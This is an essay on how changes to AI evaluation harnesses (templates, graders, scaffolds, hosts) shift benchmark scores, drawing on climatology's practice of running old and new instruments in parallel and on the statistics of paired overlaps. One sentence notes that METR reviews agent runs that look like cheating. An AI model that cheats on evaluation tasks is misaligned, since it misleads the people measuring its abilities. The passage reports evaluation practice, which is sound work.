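# Parallel runs when an AI evaluation harness changes: does the climatological overlap rule suffice?

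## What a benchmark score depends on besides the model

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure and compare what AI models can do. The result is usually a percentage, and people tend to quote it with only the model's name. But the percentage also depends on the harness, the software that words each question, sends it to the model, collects the reply, decides whether the reply is right and calculates the average. Evaluators change the harness fairly often, to fix a bug, add a tool or switch to a better one, and after the change a new score can differ from an old one even when the two models are equally good. Weather services face a similar problem when they replace a thermometer, and climatologists have a standard remedy, which is to run the old and new instruments side by side for a while and measure the difference. Whether this remedy works for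 AI benchmarks depends on what determines a score.

### One question on its way through a harness

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each, is among the simplest benchmarks. The harness first inserts each question into a prompt template, which fixes the wording and layout used for every item. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, compared the setups in four popular code libraries and found that no two were the same. The library from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ends its template with "Let's think step by step". OpenAI's simple-evals tells the model to finish with a line in the form "Answer: B". OpenAI's later gpt-oss library puts the question first and the instruction last. A fourth library, openbench, copies the simple-evals wording but always opens with a message telling the model that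 it is a helpful assistant, which simple-evals does only for some models.

The harness then sends the finished text to the model, usually over the internet to a company that hosts it, along with settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. The default temperature ranges from 0 to 1 across those four libraries. The hosting company also affects the score. Epoch AI ran the same openly available models through different hosts and got different scores, partly because some hosts returned empty or truncated replies, and Epoch AI counted failed calls as wrong answers in this test. The developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, between its own interface and the industry-standard one.

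The harness has to extract one letter from a reply that may contain pages of reasoning. It searches the text for a pattern, and if the pattern is missing, the model gets no credit for that question, however good the reasoning was. In Epoch AI's records, three older models scored between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond, where blind guessing would earn 25%, because they had put their answers in the wrong format.

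Finally, a grader compares the letter with the answer key and scores it one or zero, and the harness averages these scores over all the items. With 198 questions, an average near 77% has a standard error of about 3 points. When Epoch AI tried different templates and temperatures on one of OpenAI's open models, the scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that could be due to chance with so few questions. The template may therefore not matter much for a modern model on a simple test. Epoch AI adds that this was not always true and does not hold for longer tasks.

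### Who or what decides that an answer is right

Even simple grading, which matches text against an answer key, requires a choice of matching rule. The UK AI Security Institute's *Standard Scorers*, a documentation page for its free evaluation software Inspect, gives the example question "What is the capital of France?" with the target "Paris". The rule in the example accepts a reply that ends with the target, so "Paris is the capital of France" would fail. The same reply would pass under another rule on the page, which looks for the target anywhere in the text.

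In a second method, the harness computes how probable the model finds each possible answer and takes the most probable one as its choice, without having the model write anything. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who built the EleutherAI library, describe two common versions in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. One shows the model only the question and compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. The other also shows the options, labelled A to D, and compares the probabilities of the letters. The same model can score very differently on the two versions, though both seem reasonable ways to give the same test.

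Evaluators can grade computer code by running it. SWE-bench Verified gives the model a reported fault in a real software project and grades its repair with unit tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. The repair passes if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any others. This method is highly objective, provided the tests are sound. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in the related benchmark SWE-bench Pro whose tests require particular labels and log messages that the instructions never mention, so an otherwise correct repair fails because it lacks them.

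Open-ended work such as an essay or a research summary needs a reader to grade it. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats human experts as the gold standard but notes that they are expensive and slow. The usual substitute is a judge model, a second language model that receives the answer along with marking guidance. It can grade free-form text at scale, but it can give different verdicts on the same answer from one run to the next, and Anthropic advises checking it against human graders. The judge model is also part of the harness, so replacing it with a newer one changes the harness even if the rest of the code stays the same.

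### What a scaffold adds

A language model by itself only produces text. To repair a fault in a large program, it has to open files, run commands, read the output and try again, perhaps hundreds of times. The scaffold is the part of the harness that makes this possible, by giving the model tools, a memory of earlier steps and repeated turns. Many recent papers call the scaffold "the harness", but here the word means the whole evaluation software. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can manage, describes its routine in a running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For each new model, METR's staff choose and adjust a scaffold on a small practice set, launch six runs on every task in the main set, and then have people review any run that looks like cheating.

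Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold affects a score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the scaffold often affects the score more than the model does. In their best example, from SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under a standardized scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, while the six leading models differed by only 4.9 points under the standardized scaffold. Shi and colleagues found that the model had the larger effect. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each model under two scaffolds, and the range of the model effects was 5.2 times the range of the scaffold effects.

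These two results conflict less than they seem to. The eight models in the second study range from small, cheap ones like GPT-5-nano to the strongest of their time, while Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of nearly equal ability. A more serious problem is that most of the published scaffold gaps rest on single runs, and an agent's results can vary between identical runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models through three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified and also reran unchanged setups. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same setup. No scaffold was reliably ahead when results were averaged over the seven models.

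The differences were larger for some pairings of scaffold and model. With Qwen3.8-27B, the scaffold OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it did not continue replies that had hit a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it beat one of them by 14 points on the hard tasks. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of the harness depends on the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports a more extreme case from September 2026, in which the organization behind the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tested GPT-6 Astra twice and got 62.7% with its own harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. A small average effect therefore does not rule out a large effect on a comparison between two particular models.

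### How scores turn into a record

Evaluators mostly test a model around its release and then move on to the next. METR's page, for example, dates the addition of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to September 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 to December, GPT-5.4 to April 10, 2026 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to April 15. Readers line up the scores by date and treat the slope as progress. Anthropic does this when it writes that language models went from 40% to more than 80% on SWE-bench Verified in a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) does the same when it reports a rise on that benchmark from about 60% in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. But a later chart in the report puts the best model at 76.8% as of February 2026. Both figures can be right, because the first is a share of the human baseline and the second is a raw percentage that covers only runs under one scaffold, which the editors chose so that differences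 would reflect the models. A reader who joined the two series would wrongly infer a steep decline.

Less visible splices of this kind are common. Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a margin of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but could not identify which ones, because evaluators often do not publish their prompts and temperatures. Developers also revise their published scores. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI raised some of GPT-6 Astra's scores after the launch, in a post with a note in small print that each score is the maximum at any effort setting.

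Epoch AI runs its own tests with consistent, documented settings. The EleutherAI library gives every task a version number and raises it whenever a change affects scoring. Readers can see from the version number that something changed, but not by how much.

### Sixty and sixty-eight

Suppose an evaluator tested model A last year and got 60%, then replaced the harness, tested model B this year and got 68%. (The numbers are invented.) Write *g* for the gain from A to B when both use the same harness, and *h* for the effect of the new harness on any one model. Leaving chance aside, the record contains a single fact about the two:

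*g* + *h* = 68 − 60 = 8

One equation cannot fix two unknowns, and every row below fits it.

| Effect of the new harness (*h*) | Gain from A to B (*g*) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +8 | B is better, and the harness made no difference |
| +4 | +4 | Half the rise is real |
| +8 | 0 | The models are equally good |
| +12 | −4 | B is worse than A |
| −5 | +13 | A harsher harness hid part of a large gain |

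No amount of extra precision on the 60 or the 68 would help to choose between the rows.

A weather station has the same problem when its staff replace a thermometer without running the old and new ones side by side. If the yearly average then rises from 10.0 to 10.8 °C, the year may have been warmer, the new thermometer may read high, or both. Climatologists use the term "break" for a jump caused by a change in measurement rather than in the weather. Breaks are not rare. For example, recorded temperatures fell when American stations switched from liquid-in-glass to electrical thermometers.

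The solution is an overlap, a period or set of cases measured with both the old and the new setup. While both thermometers are at the same station, they are exposed to the same weather, so a steady difference between them comes from the instruments. Climatologists ask for several years of overlap where possible. Evaluators have one advantage, which is that they can retest last year's model if it is still available, whereas climatologists can't remeasure last year's weather. When METR (2026) changed both its tasks and its software, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available.

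In the invented case, the estimated effect of the harness could depend on which model the evaluator reruns. If model A scores 65% under the new harness, up from 60% under the old one, the harness adds 5 points and the real gain from A to B is 3. If model B scores 66% under the old harness, compared with 68% under the new one, the harness adds 2 points and the real gain is 6. Both calculations are correct and total 8 points. They differ because the new harness helps A more than it helps B. An evaluator who reran only A and subtracted 5 points from every new score would put B at 63% on the old scale, 3 points too low.

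Real gaps can be much wider than that. Biderman and colleagues graded several models on the ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, by both of the probability methods described above. Falcon-7B scored 40.2% when the harness compared full answer texts and 25.9% when it compared letters. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with answer texts and 72.4% with letters. If an evaluator had tested Falcon with answer texts, then switched to letters for Mistral, the recorded score would have risen by 32 points. The gap between the models is 10 points when both are graded with answer texts and 46.5 when both are graded with letters. The margin of error on each score is under 3 points, so chance explains little of these differences. An overlap on Falcon alone would have suggested that the new method lowers a model's score by 14 points, but it raised Mistral's by 22.

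Measuring with both setups makes the two halves of a record comparable only if the difference between the setups also holds where just one was used. Two thermometers at one station at least respond to the same air, and the difference between them has some chance of holding from one month to the next. On a benchmark, the models that nobody retested would have to shift by about as much as the retested ones, or at least by an amount that an evaluator could predict from them. The old and new scores would also have to measure the same ability, which is not at all obvious for Falcon, since it scored 40% by one method and close to blind guessing by the other.

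## The overlap rule in climatology

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, advises weather services to run old and new instruments in parallel whenever they change equipment. In its guidance page *Managing changes*, WMO calls this the best practice for keeping a climate record intact. The Global Climate Observing System (GCOS), an international programme that coordinates climate measurements, gives the same advice in its monitoring principles. Governments adopted ten such principles under the UN climate convention in 1999. The second on GCOS's list requires "a suitable period of overlap" between old and new systems but doesn't specify how long it should be.

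GCOS revised the principles in 2024 and moved overlap into the fourth, which covers managing changes. According to GCOS's *About Essential Climate Variables*, an overlap should now last long enough to determine the biases between the instruments and keep the record consistent. GCOS had previously used that wording only for satellites. GCOS defines a sufficient overlap by these two purposes and doesn't specify a number of months.

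### How long an overlap should last

Other sources give specific lengths for the overlap, but they differ. WMO's *Guidelines for Managing Changes in Climate Observation Programmes* (Street, Allsopp and Durocher, 2007) recommends at least one year and preferably two. Its later discussion of deriving adjustments from daily readings recommends at least two years and preferably five. WMO's 2020 guidelines on homogenization, the practice of finding breaks in a climate record and adjusting for them, recommend at least one year and preferably two or more.

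The US National Weather Service, in *General Instructions for Terrestrial-Based In-Situ Instrument and Algorithm Intercomparisons* (2005), prefers five years of dual operation when the sensor or the site changes significantly. It estimates that one year captures the seasonal differences at a confidence level of 81% to 86%, depending on the variable, and that a second year raises this only to between 84% and 89%. Temperature reaches 90% in the third year and precipitation after about 4.7 years. Ten years would give 93% to 95%, but the service thinks this would probably cost too much. It does not explain how it calculated these levels, so any single figure is less useful than the general pattern, which is that the first year supplies most of the information and each further year adds less.

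*Measurements at Automatic Weather Stations*, a chapter of WMO's manual on instruments, recommends a different overlap period for each type of variable. The preliminary 2018 edition recommends 12 months for wind, 24 for temperature, humidity, sunshine and evaporation, and 60 for precipitation. Shorter periods can be enough in the tropics and on islands. Precipitation probably needs the longest overlap because rain falls on only some days and in very uneven amounts, so each month yields little evidence for comparing two gauges. But WMO then suggests 24 months as a "useful compromise" for the whole station, which is less than half the period it recommends for precipitation.

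The advice has become more lenient over time. A footnote in an older edition of *Measurements at automatic weather stations* cites a 1989 WMO text, under which three years of overlap were the minimum and five were preferable. The matching footnote in the newer edition cites a 2013 text, under which at least two years are preferable. The change presumably reflects what weather services can afford, since the weather is no easier to sample than it was in 1989.

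### From paired readings to an adjustment

Suppose a service wants to replace a glass thermometer with an electrical one. Its staff install the new thermometer beside the old one and, as Street and colleagues advise, keep the location and procedures the same as far as they can. The National Weather Service adds that the instruments should be as close together as possible without shading each other or disturbing each other's wind. It also says that the two readings in a pair should be no further apart than a tenth of the sensor's response time, so that both instruments sample practically the same air, and that successive pairs should be at least four response times apart, so that each pair adds some new information.

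The staff archive both series in full, along with their metadata (the history of the instruments, site, calibrations and procedures). If someone later finds a fault in the correction, they will need both sets of readings to redo it.

The difference series is each new reading minus the old reading taken at the same moment. If the old thermometer reads 24.3 °C and 18.1 °C on two consecutive July afternoons, and the new one reads 24.0 °C and 17.8 °C, the weather has changed by more than six degrees but the difference is −0.3 °C both times. Because the weather cancels out, a few years of paired readings can reveal an offset of a few tenths of a degree.

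The July adjustment is the average difference over all the July days. Adding it to the old July readings puts them on the new thermometer's scale, and the other months work the same way. Together, the twelve adjustments form a simple transfer function, a formula that converts one setup's readings into the other's. The simplest transfer function is an offset, a single constant added to every reading.

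A constant correction for each month would still be wrong if the difference grew with the temperature. The National Weather Service therefore requires analysts to sort the readings into at least three classes by size and check whether the difference changes between them. It wants them to look at extremes as well as averages. The analysis goes to the national climate data centre to keep it free of influence from the office responsible for the new equipment.

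### Why an overlap needs every season

A thermometer measures its own temperature, which matches that of the air only if nothing else heats or cools it. Stations therefore house thermometers in a screen, traditionally a white slatted box, which keeps off the sun and lets the air through. No screen does this perfectly. On a bright, still day, the sun warms the box and there is little wind to carry the heat away. Snow on the ground also reflects extra sunlight into it from below. Two screens of different designs may then give noticeably different readings, though their readings may hardly differ on a cloudy, windy day. The National Weather Service lists snow cover, weak wind and strong sunshine among the causes of large differences, and it wants comparison sites to cover the widest range of conditions expected in normal use.

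Seasonal effects can reverse the sign of a correction. KNMI, the Dutch weather service, moved a station from the airport at Valkenburg to Voorschoten, 3.2 km away and slightly further from the sea. Brandsma (2022), in *Analysis of parallel measurements of the automatic weather stations Valkenburg and Voorschoten*, compared 21 months of readings from the two sites, which had the same standard sensors and quality ratings. Daily maximum temperatures at Voorschoten were 0.34 °C higher in April but 0.33 °C lower in July. If KNMI had compared the stations only in spring, it would have corrected the summer readings in the wrong direction.

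Minimum temperatures were lower at Voorschoten in every month, by from 0.15 °C in June to 0.69 °C in August, and the difference at night also depended on wind direction. Brandsma concluded that climatologists cannot treat Voorschoten as a continuation of Valkenburg, although the parallel readings can supply corrections for some purposes. For wind speed, however, Brandsma accepted the new station as a continuation, as long as users first correct both series for the roughness of the surrounding land.

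### When to stop

Street and colleagues suggest basing the length of the overlap on the data. The service calculates the uncertainty of each monthly adjustment and ends the overlap when, for example, every uncertainty is within ±0.2 °C at the 95% confidence level.

An invented example shows how long this might take. Suppose that the average July difference between two thermometers varies from year to year with a standard deviation *s* of 0.1 °C. After *n* Julys, the adjustment is the mean of *n* yearly values, and the half-width of its 95% confidence interval is

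half-width = *t* · *s* / √*n*

The multiplier *t* comes from Student's t distribution, and it is large when *n* is small because a few values give a poor estimate of the true spread. If the measured spread is 0.1 °C throughout, the results are as follows.

| Julys measured | *t* | Half-width (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.12 |

The service can end the overlap only after the fourth July, so two years would be too short. With a standard deviation of 0.05 °C it could stop after the third July, and with 0.2 °C it would have to wait until after the seventh.

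Most of this waiting is needed to estimate the spread. If the service already knew from similar stations that the standard deviation was 0.1 °C, the multiplier would be 1.96 from the start, and a single July would just meet the target, with a half-width of 0.196 °C. So a service that has seen the same change of instrument elsewhere may be justified in stopping sooner.

Brandsma worked from daily values instead, which provide about 30 values for each month of each year. But one day's weather resembles the next, so 31 days in July are not 31 independent measurements. To allow for this, Brandsma multiplied the usual standard error, *s*/√*n*, by √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between one day's value and the next. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about 1.7, and the 31 days are equivalent to about ten independent measurements.

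The Dutch overlap ran from August 2014 to April 2016, so it contained only one July. This method still gives an error bar for July, but the error bar shows only how precisely the readings determine the average difference under conditions like those of July 2015. If that month had unusual winds or sunshine, the difference in other Julys could lie well outside the error bar.

A tolerance of 0.2 °C is not very strict either. The National Weather Service notes that changes as small as 0.1 °C in a decade matter for climate research. Averaging over many stations reduces the error if each station's adjustment comes from its own overlap. If a service compares the instruments at a few sites and applies the result everywhere, every station gets the same error, which averaging does not remove.

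Weather services still do this, because installing both old and new instruments at every site would be impractical. Meteorological Technology International, a trade magazine, reported in January 2025 that KNMI would replace the hand-held rain gauges of its more than 300 volunteer observers and run old and new gauges together for two years at eight locations. Anyone who uses those eight comparisons to adjust the other volunteers' records has to assume that the gauges differ by similar amounts elsewhere.

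### What an overlap costs, and why services skip it

The Australian Bureau of Meteorology has run parallel observations since the mid-1990s, when it was replacing manual stations with automatic ones. By September 2005 it had comparison data from about 31 sites. It aimed for two years at each site, but many had more than five. Street and colleagues put the direct cost of two years at all 31 sites at A$505,840, or about A$16,300 per site. Payments to observers, who kept taking manual readings twice a day, made up A$444,638 of this. Closing the old sites cost another A$46,500, and inspections, data transmission and replacement thermometers together cost less than A$15,000.

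Administration, data management and analysis added about A$43,000, mostly for four and a half months of a meteorologist's time. The whole programme cost about 0.3% of what the bureau spent on collecting and managing observations over two years. The authors call it "Money well spent!" Canadian estimates were higher, at nearly C$14,000 per site per year, most of it for inspection, repairs and spare parts.

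Even so, the Australian figures help explain why services skip overlaps. Nearly 90% of the direct cost went on observers, and services automate stations partly to save on observers. An overlap postpones that saving. Statistical adjustment from neighbouring stations looks cheap by comparison, since the bureau could use it to develop a national dataset for around A$180,000.

Besides money, an overlap requires space for a second set of rain gauges and wind instruments, which the landowner may not be willing to lease, and staff to inspect and repair two systems. Many changes are also unplanned, because a storm wrecks the equipment or the service loses access to the site. Regulation can force a change too. WMO notes that the Minamata Convention, in force since August 2017, bans the production, import and export of weather instruments that contain mercury. A service that breaks its old mercury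 thermometer halfway through an overlap may therefore be unable to buy another.

KNMI's experience at Valkenburg shows that strict rules don't guarantee a full overlap. Its protocol prescribes two years of parallel measurements for any move of more than 100 metres, and staff may close the old site only after completing a public report on the results. Brandsma explains that KNMI could meet neither requirement. Construction work would close the airport station at an unknown date, and KNMI had hesitated to set up the new one, probably because of a reorganization and budget cuts. The old station shut down in May 2016, and the report appeared in 2022.

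Sometimes a weather service goes to considerable trouble to avoid this. Observers at Beatrice, Ontario, had kept a weather record since the 1860s when the landowner prepared to sell. Because a buyer might not have wanted the station, Canada bought the part of the property it stood on, according to Street and colleagues, and ran parallel observations there for more than two years.

### Five conditions behind the rule

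Applying an average difference measured over a few years to decades of readings is reasonable only under five conditions. Climatologists state some of these and assume the others, usually because they are easy to meet with thermometers. An evaluator who uses the rule for a benchmark needs all five to hold.

An overlap comparison requires both setups to respond to the same quantity. Two thermometers do, so instructions for comparing them hardly need to mention this requirement. WMO raises it for automatic stations that replace human judgement, where it isn't met. An observer estimates cloud cover by looking at the whole sky, but an automatic station usually derives it from a ceilometer, which detects only cloud directly overhead and so samples a line through the sky as the clouds drift past. WMO describes the two kinds of observation as "distinctly different", and Street and colleagues advise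 against expecting one to replicate the other. They also mention automatic gauges that stopped recording snow separately from rain. A five-year overlap between an observer and a ceilometer would give a very precise average difference, but nobody could use it to infer what the observer would have seen on a particular day.

The difference between the setups also has to be predictable from conditions that the service knows. The National Weather Service implies this when it tells analysts to compare the differences with measurements of sun, wind and cloud. It doesn't mention that a correction to old readings can use only what someone recorded at the time. At Valkenburg and Voorschoten, for example, the difference at night depended on the wind direction. KNMI could correct for this in years with hourly wind data. For earlier years it would have to use a monthly average and assume that the mix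 of winds was about the same.

Climatologists are most explicit that the overlap should cover the conditions in which people will later use the adjustment. Street and colleagues want the two systems to run through the full range of the site's climate, which is why every recommended overlap lasts at least a year. But a few years of overlap will probably not include the hottest or coldest days of a record that may be a century long, so any adjustment to those days is an extrapolation.

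During the overlap, the old setup must still behave as it did when it produced the record. To keep it stable, National Weather Service staff calibrate all the sensors before, during and after the comparison, and they may not modify the equipment without approval from the people in charge. But these steps don't show that the instrument behaved the same way twenty years earlier, which the instructions largely assume. At Vernon in British Columbia, the temperature record jumped in 1991 after staff cleaned and repainted the screen and replaced the thermometers. An overlap in 1990 would have measured the offset with a dirty screen and old thermometers, and that offset could have been wrong for the years when both were new.

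The surroundings can change too, even during a comparison. KNMI measured temperatures in parallel at five sites in De Bilt from May 2003 to June 2005, and during the experiment a major renovation altered the ground 12 metres west of the operational site.

Finally, an overlap is possible only if someone can keep the old setup running. Street and colleagues say that parallel observation works best for planned changes. For unplanned changes, they suggest rebuilding a copy of the old setup or estimating the break from neighbouring stations, but they consider both less reliable than a true overlap.

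Neighbouring stations are useful even after a successful overlap, and WMO's 2020 guidelines recommend checking parallel data against them. The difference series cancels out everything that affects both instruments equally, including site changes as well as weather. If a new car park warms the whole site halfway through the overlap, both thermometers read higher by the same amount and their difference stays the same. Only a comparison with stations elsewhere would reveal that the site has become warmer than it was for most of the record.

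## Designing an overlap for an evaluation and reading the result

Weather services need years of overlap because they have to wait for different weather conditions to occur. An evaluator can often run a model through both harnesses within days, and waiting longer would add nothing because a stored model doesn't change with the seasons. However, a new harness may affect a terse model and a long-winded one quite differently, much as a new thermometer screen affects readings differently on sunny and cloudy days. The overlap therefore has to include a varied set of models and items, with each model run under both harnesses on the same items and repeat runs to show how far a score moves when nothing has changed.

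### Which changes need an overlap

Running an overlap after every code edit is impractical, so maintainers sort the changes first. Inspect Evals is a public collection of more than 200 evaluation tasks for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software. Its *Task Versioning* policy gives every task a version such as 3-A. The maintainers raise the number when a change could make the same model's results non-comparable. Their examples are bug fixes that affect results, new scoring logic, a changed dataset, prompt or template, and new parameter values that influence the model or the scoring. They raise the letter when a change could break other people's code, such as renaming the setting "max_toks" to "max_tokens". Scores from 3-A remain comparable with scores from 3-B, but perhaps not with scores from 4-B.

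A companion guide, Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, works through a case from MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. In February 2026 the maintainers moved it from version 3-A to 4-B and raised the time limit to six minutes per sample. The guide supposes that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on version 3 and GPT-5 scored 95.5% on version 4. The longer time limit could explain part or all of the rise. The guide suggests either rerunning GPT-4o on the new version or running GPT-5 on the old one, and gives the following illustrative results for both.

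| | Version 3 | Version 4 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 92.0% | +1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 94.0% | 95.5% | +1.5 |
| Gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 3.1 | 3.5 | |

Either remedy gives a fair comparison of the two models under one time limit. Rerunning old models gets expensive because evaluators must retest every model that anyone still wants to compare. Testing new models on the old version keeps any faults the maintainers have since fixed. The guide presents the remedies as alternatives, but an evaluator who applied both would have a small overlap of two models measured under both versions.

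Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* counts two results as comparable when their version numbers match. But the version number covers only the task, not the rest of the setup, such as which company hosts the model.

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of tasks that AI agents carry out in a command-line terminal. Its team sorts changes by how much of the old work it can keep. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* gives each task a three-part version number like those used for ordinary software.

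| Kind of change | What changed | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Nothing that meaningfully affects scores | Reuse them |
| Minor | The grader, if it runs in a separate container from the agent | Regrade the saved files |
| Major | The agent's environment, significantly | Rerun the agents |

A benchmark's own version follows the largest change among its tasks, so altering one environment produces a new major version of the whole benchmark, although only that task needs new runs. Harbor, the evaluation software the team built for Terminal-Bench, compares stored attempts with the new version and identifies which to regrade or rerun.

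Regrading provides an overlap between the old and new graders with almost no extra work. According to Harbor's *Regrade*, the software reuses the agent's recorded work, recomputes only the verdict and keeps the original result. It then prints how many verdicts went up, how many went down and how the average changed. It can't regrade a run that failed to save a file the new grader needs.

The scheme's weakness is that somebody has to label an edit a harmless "patch" before anyone has measured its effect. Shi and colleagues, who moved more than 80 benchmarks to Harbor, found that small differences in templates, default settings or scoring scripts can shift a score by several points. If there is doubt about a patch, it should get at least a short parallel run.

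### Keeping everything else the same

Harbor's rules for moving a benchmark from its original software are about as close as AI evaluation comes to WMO's guidelines. Contributors must run the original and Harbor versions in parallel, which Harbor calls parity experiments. Harbor's *Adapters (Agent Guide)* requires both runs to use the same agent version, prompts, tools, temperature and time limits. It also requires the model's exact dated name, since a company can redirect a general name to a newer release.

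Contributors first try five to ten tasks on both sides, then complete one full run on each side before going on to three. They are not allowed to finish all three runs on one side first, because a bug found later would make those runs useless. If a run crashes, they have to fix the fault and repeat the run instead of recording a low score.

If the scores still disagree, contributors list the tasks that only one version solved. A roughly even split between the versions suggests chance, while a lopsided one suggests a fault in the new version. Contributors also look for tasks that fail under Harbor in every run but sometimes pass under the original. Liu and Han made a similar check on their scaffolds with two Qwen models. They found 12 cases in which only one of two scaffolds solved a task in each of two runs. It was the same scaffold both times in 5 cases and a different one in 7, which is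 about what chance would produce.

### Pairing results by item

Benchmark items vary enormously in difficulty. Comparing each item with itself removes most of that variation, just as subtracting one thermometer's reading from another's removes the weather. Suppose that *n* items go through both harnesses, and that the new harness turns *b* failures into passes and *c* passes into failures. Then

shift = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

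standard error ≈ √(*b* + *c*) / *n*

The second formula is a good approximation when the shift is small. With 500 items, 40 new passes and 25 new failures, the shift is 3 points and its standard error is 1.6, which gives a 95% margin of just over 3 points. An evaluator who knew only the two totals, both near 60%, would have to treat the runs as unrelated samples, and the margin would be about 6 points.

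Running each question several times reduces the error further. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, from data noise, which depends on which questions are in the test. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for the difference between unpaired single runs to be significant. Pairing the results by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, as does averaging over repeats, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang compared models, but the same arithmetic applies to harnesses.

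Repeats are especially useful in an overlap. If the old and new harnesses use exactly the same questions, and the evaluator only wants to convert scores on those questions, data noise doesn't matter, and enough repeats can make the remaining prediction noise as small as the evaluator likes. Existing software such as Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026) can line up two sets of results question by question. It also gives each score a minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference that an evaluator could reliably tell from noise.

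Liu and Han's results show that a single run can mislead even with pairing and 445 tasks. In their first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scores under the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, one scaffold trailed another by 3.4 points, a significant difference even after correction for multiple comparisons. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

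The choice of items for the overlap also matters. With the same model, OpenCode led one rival by 14 points on the hardest tasks but by less than 2 points on the other 445. An evaluator who ran the overlap only on the hard tasks to save money, then applied the result to the whole benchmark, would have made a large false correction.

### Five models and a sixth

Suppose an evaluator runs five models under both harnesses and gets the following shifts. (The numbers are invented.)

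| Model | Shift (points) | Distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| P | +2 | −1 |
| Q | +3 | 0 |
| R | +1 | −2 |
| S | +8 | +5 |
| T | +1 | −2 |

The mean shift is 15/5 = 3 points. The squared distances from the mean add up to 34, so the standard deviation *s* is √(34/4), or 2.9 points. With five models the multiplier *t* from Student's distribution is 2.78. The 95% interval for the mean shift is

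3 ± *t* · *s* / √5 = 3 ± 3.6, or −0.6 to 6.6

This interval describes the average shift over many models of this kind. It would be the right one for deciding whether the new harness raises scores in general.

Now suppose a sixth model scored 60% under the old harness and nobody can rerun it. The evaluator wants to know what it would have scored under the new one. The sixth model has its own shift, which will differ from the average just as the first five do. The uncertainty therefore has two parts, the error in the estimated mean, with variance *s*²/5, and the sixth model's own distance from the mean, with variance *s*². Together they give

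3 ± *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/5) = 3 ± 8.9, or −5.9 to 11.9

Statisticians call this a prediction interval, and it is the one that applies when converting an untested model's score. The best guess for the sixth model is 63%, but the overlap is consistent with anything from 54% to 72%. That range is too wide for ranking strong models like the six that Zhang and colleagues compared, which were less than 5 points apart.

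Testing more models narrows the interval for the mean much more than the interval for an untested model. With 20 models and the same standard deviation, the interval for the mean would shrink to ±1.4 points, but the interval for an untested model would still be ±6.3 points. The latter would not fall below ±5.7 points however many models were tested.

The reason is the model-by-harness interaction. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of models and scaffolds on medical tasks, splits each score into an overall mean, a model effect, a harness effect, an interaction between the two, and noise between repeated runs. Subtracting a model's old score from its new one cancels the overall mean and the model effect, leaving the harness effect, which is the same for every model, plus the interaction and the noise. In the invented example, the harness effect is about 3 points. The distances −1, 0, −2,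 +5 and −2 contain both interaction and noise, and only repeated runs can separate them.

The noise can be estimated from the share of items whose outcome changes on a plain rerun. If that share is 13%, the median in Liu and Han's hard set, then the noise in each shift on a 500-item benchmark has a variance of 0.13/500, or 2.6 squared percentage points. The observed variance is 8.5, so about 5.9 would come from the interaction. Running each model four times under each harness would cut the noise variance to about 0.65 and narrow the prediction interval from ±8.9 to ±7.8. Testing 20 models once each would take the same number of runs and narrow it to ±6.3. Once the evaluator knows roughly how large the noise is, further money is better spent on more models than on repeats.

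All these intervals assume that the sixth model comes from the same population as the others and that the shifts are roughly normally distributed, but five values are too few to check this. Without model S, the other four would have given a prediction interval of −1.7 to 5.2 points, well below S's actual shift of 8. An outlier like S is a reason to read the transcripts. Liu and Han did this for OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B and found that the length limit had cut short 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. When they reran the affected tasks with a higher limit, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, though this could still be chance (*p* = 0.076). If such a cause is confirmed, the evaluator can treat verbose models as a separate group with their own correction, as KNMI could correct for wind direction.

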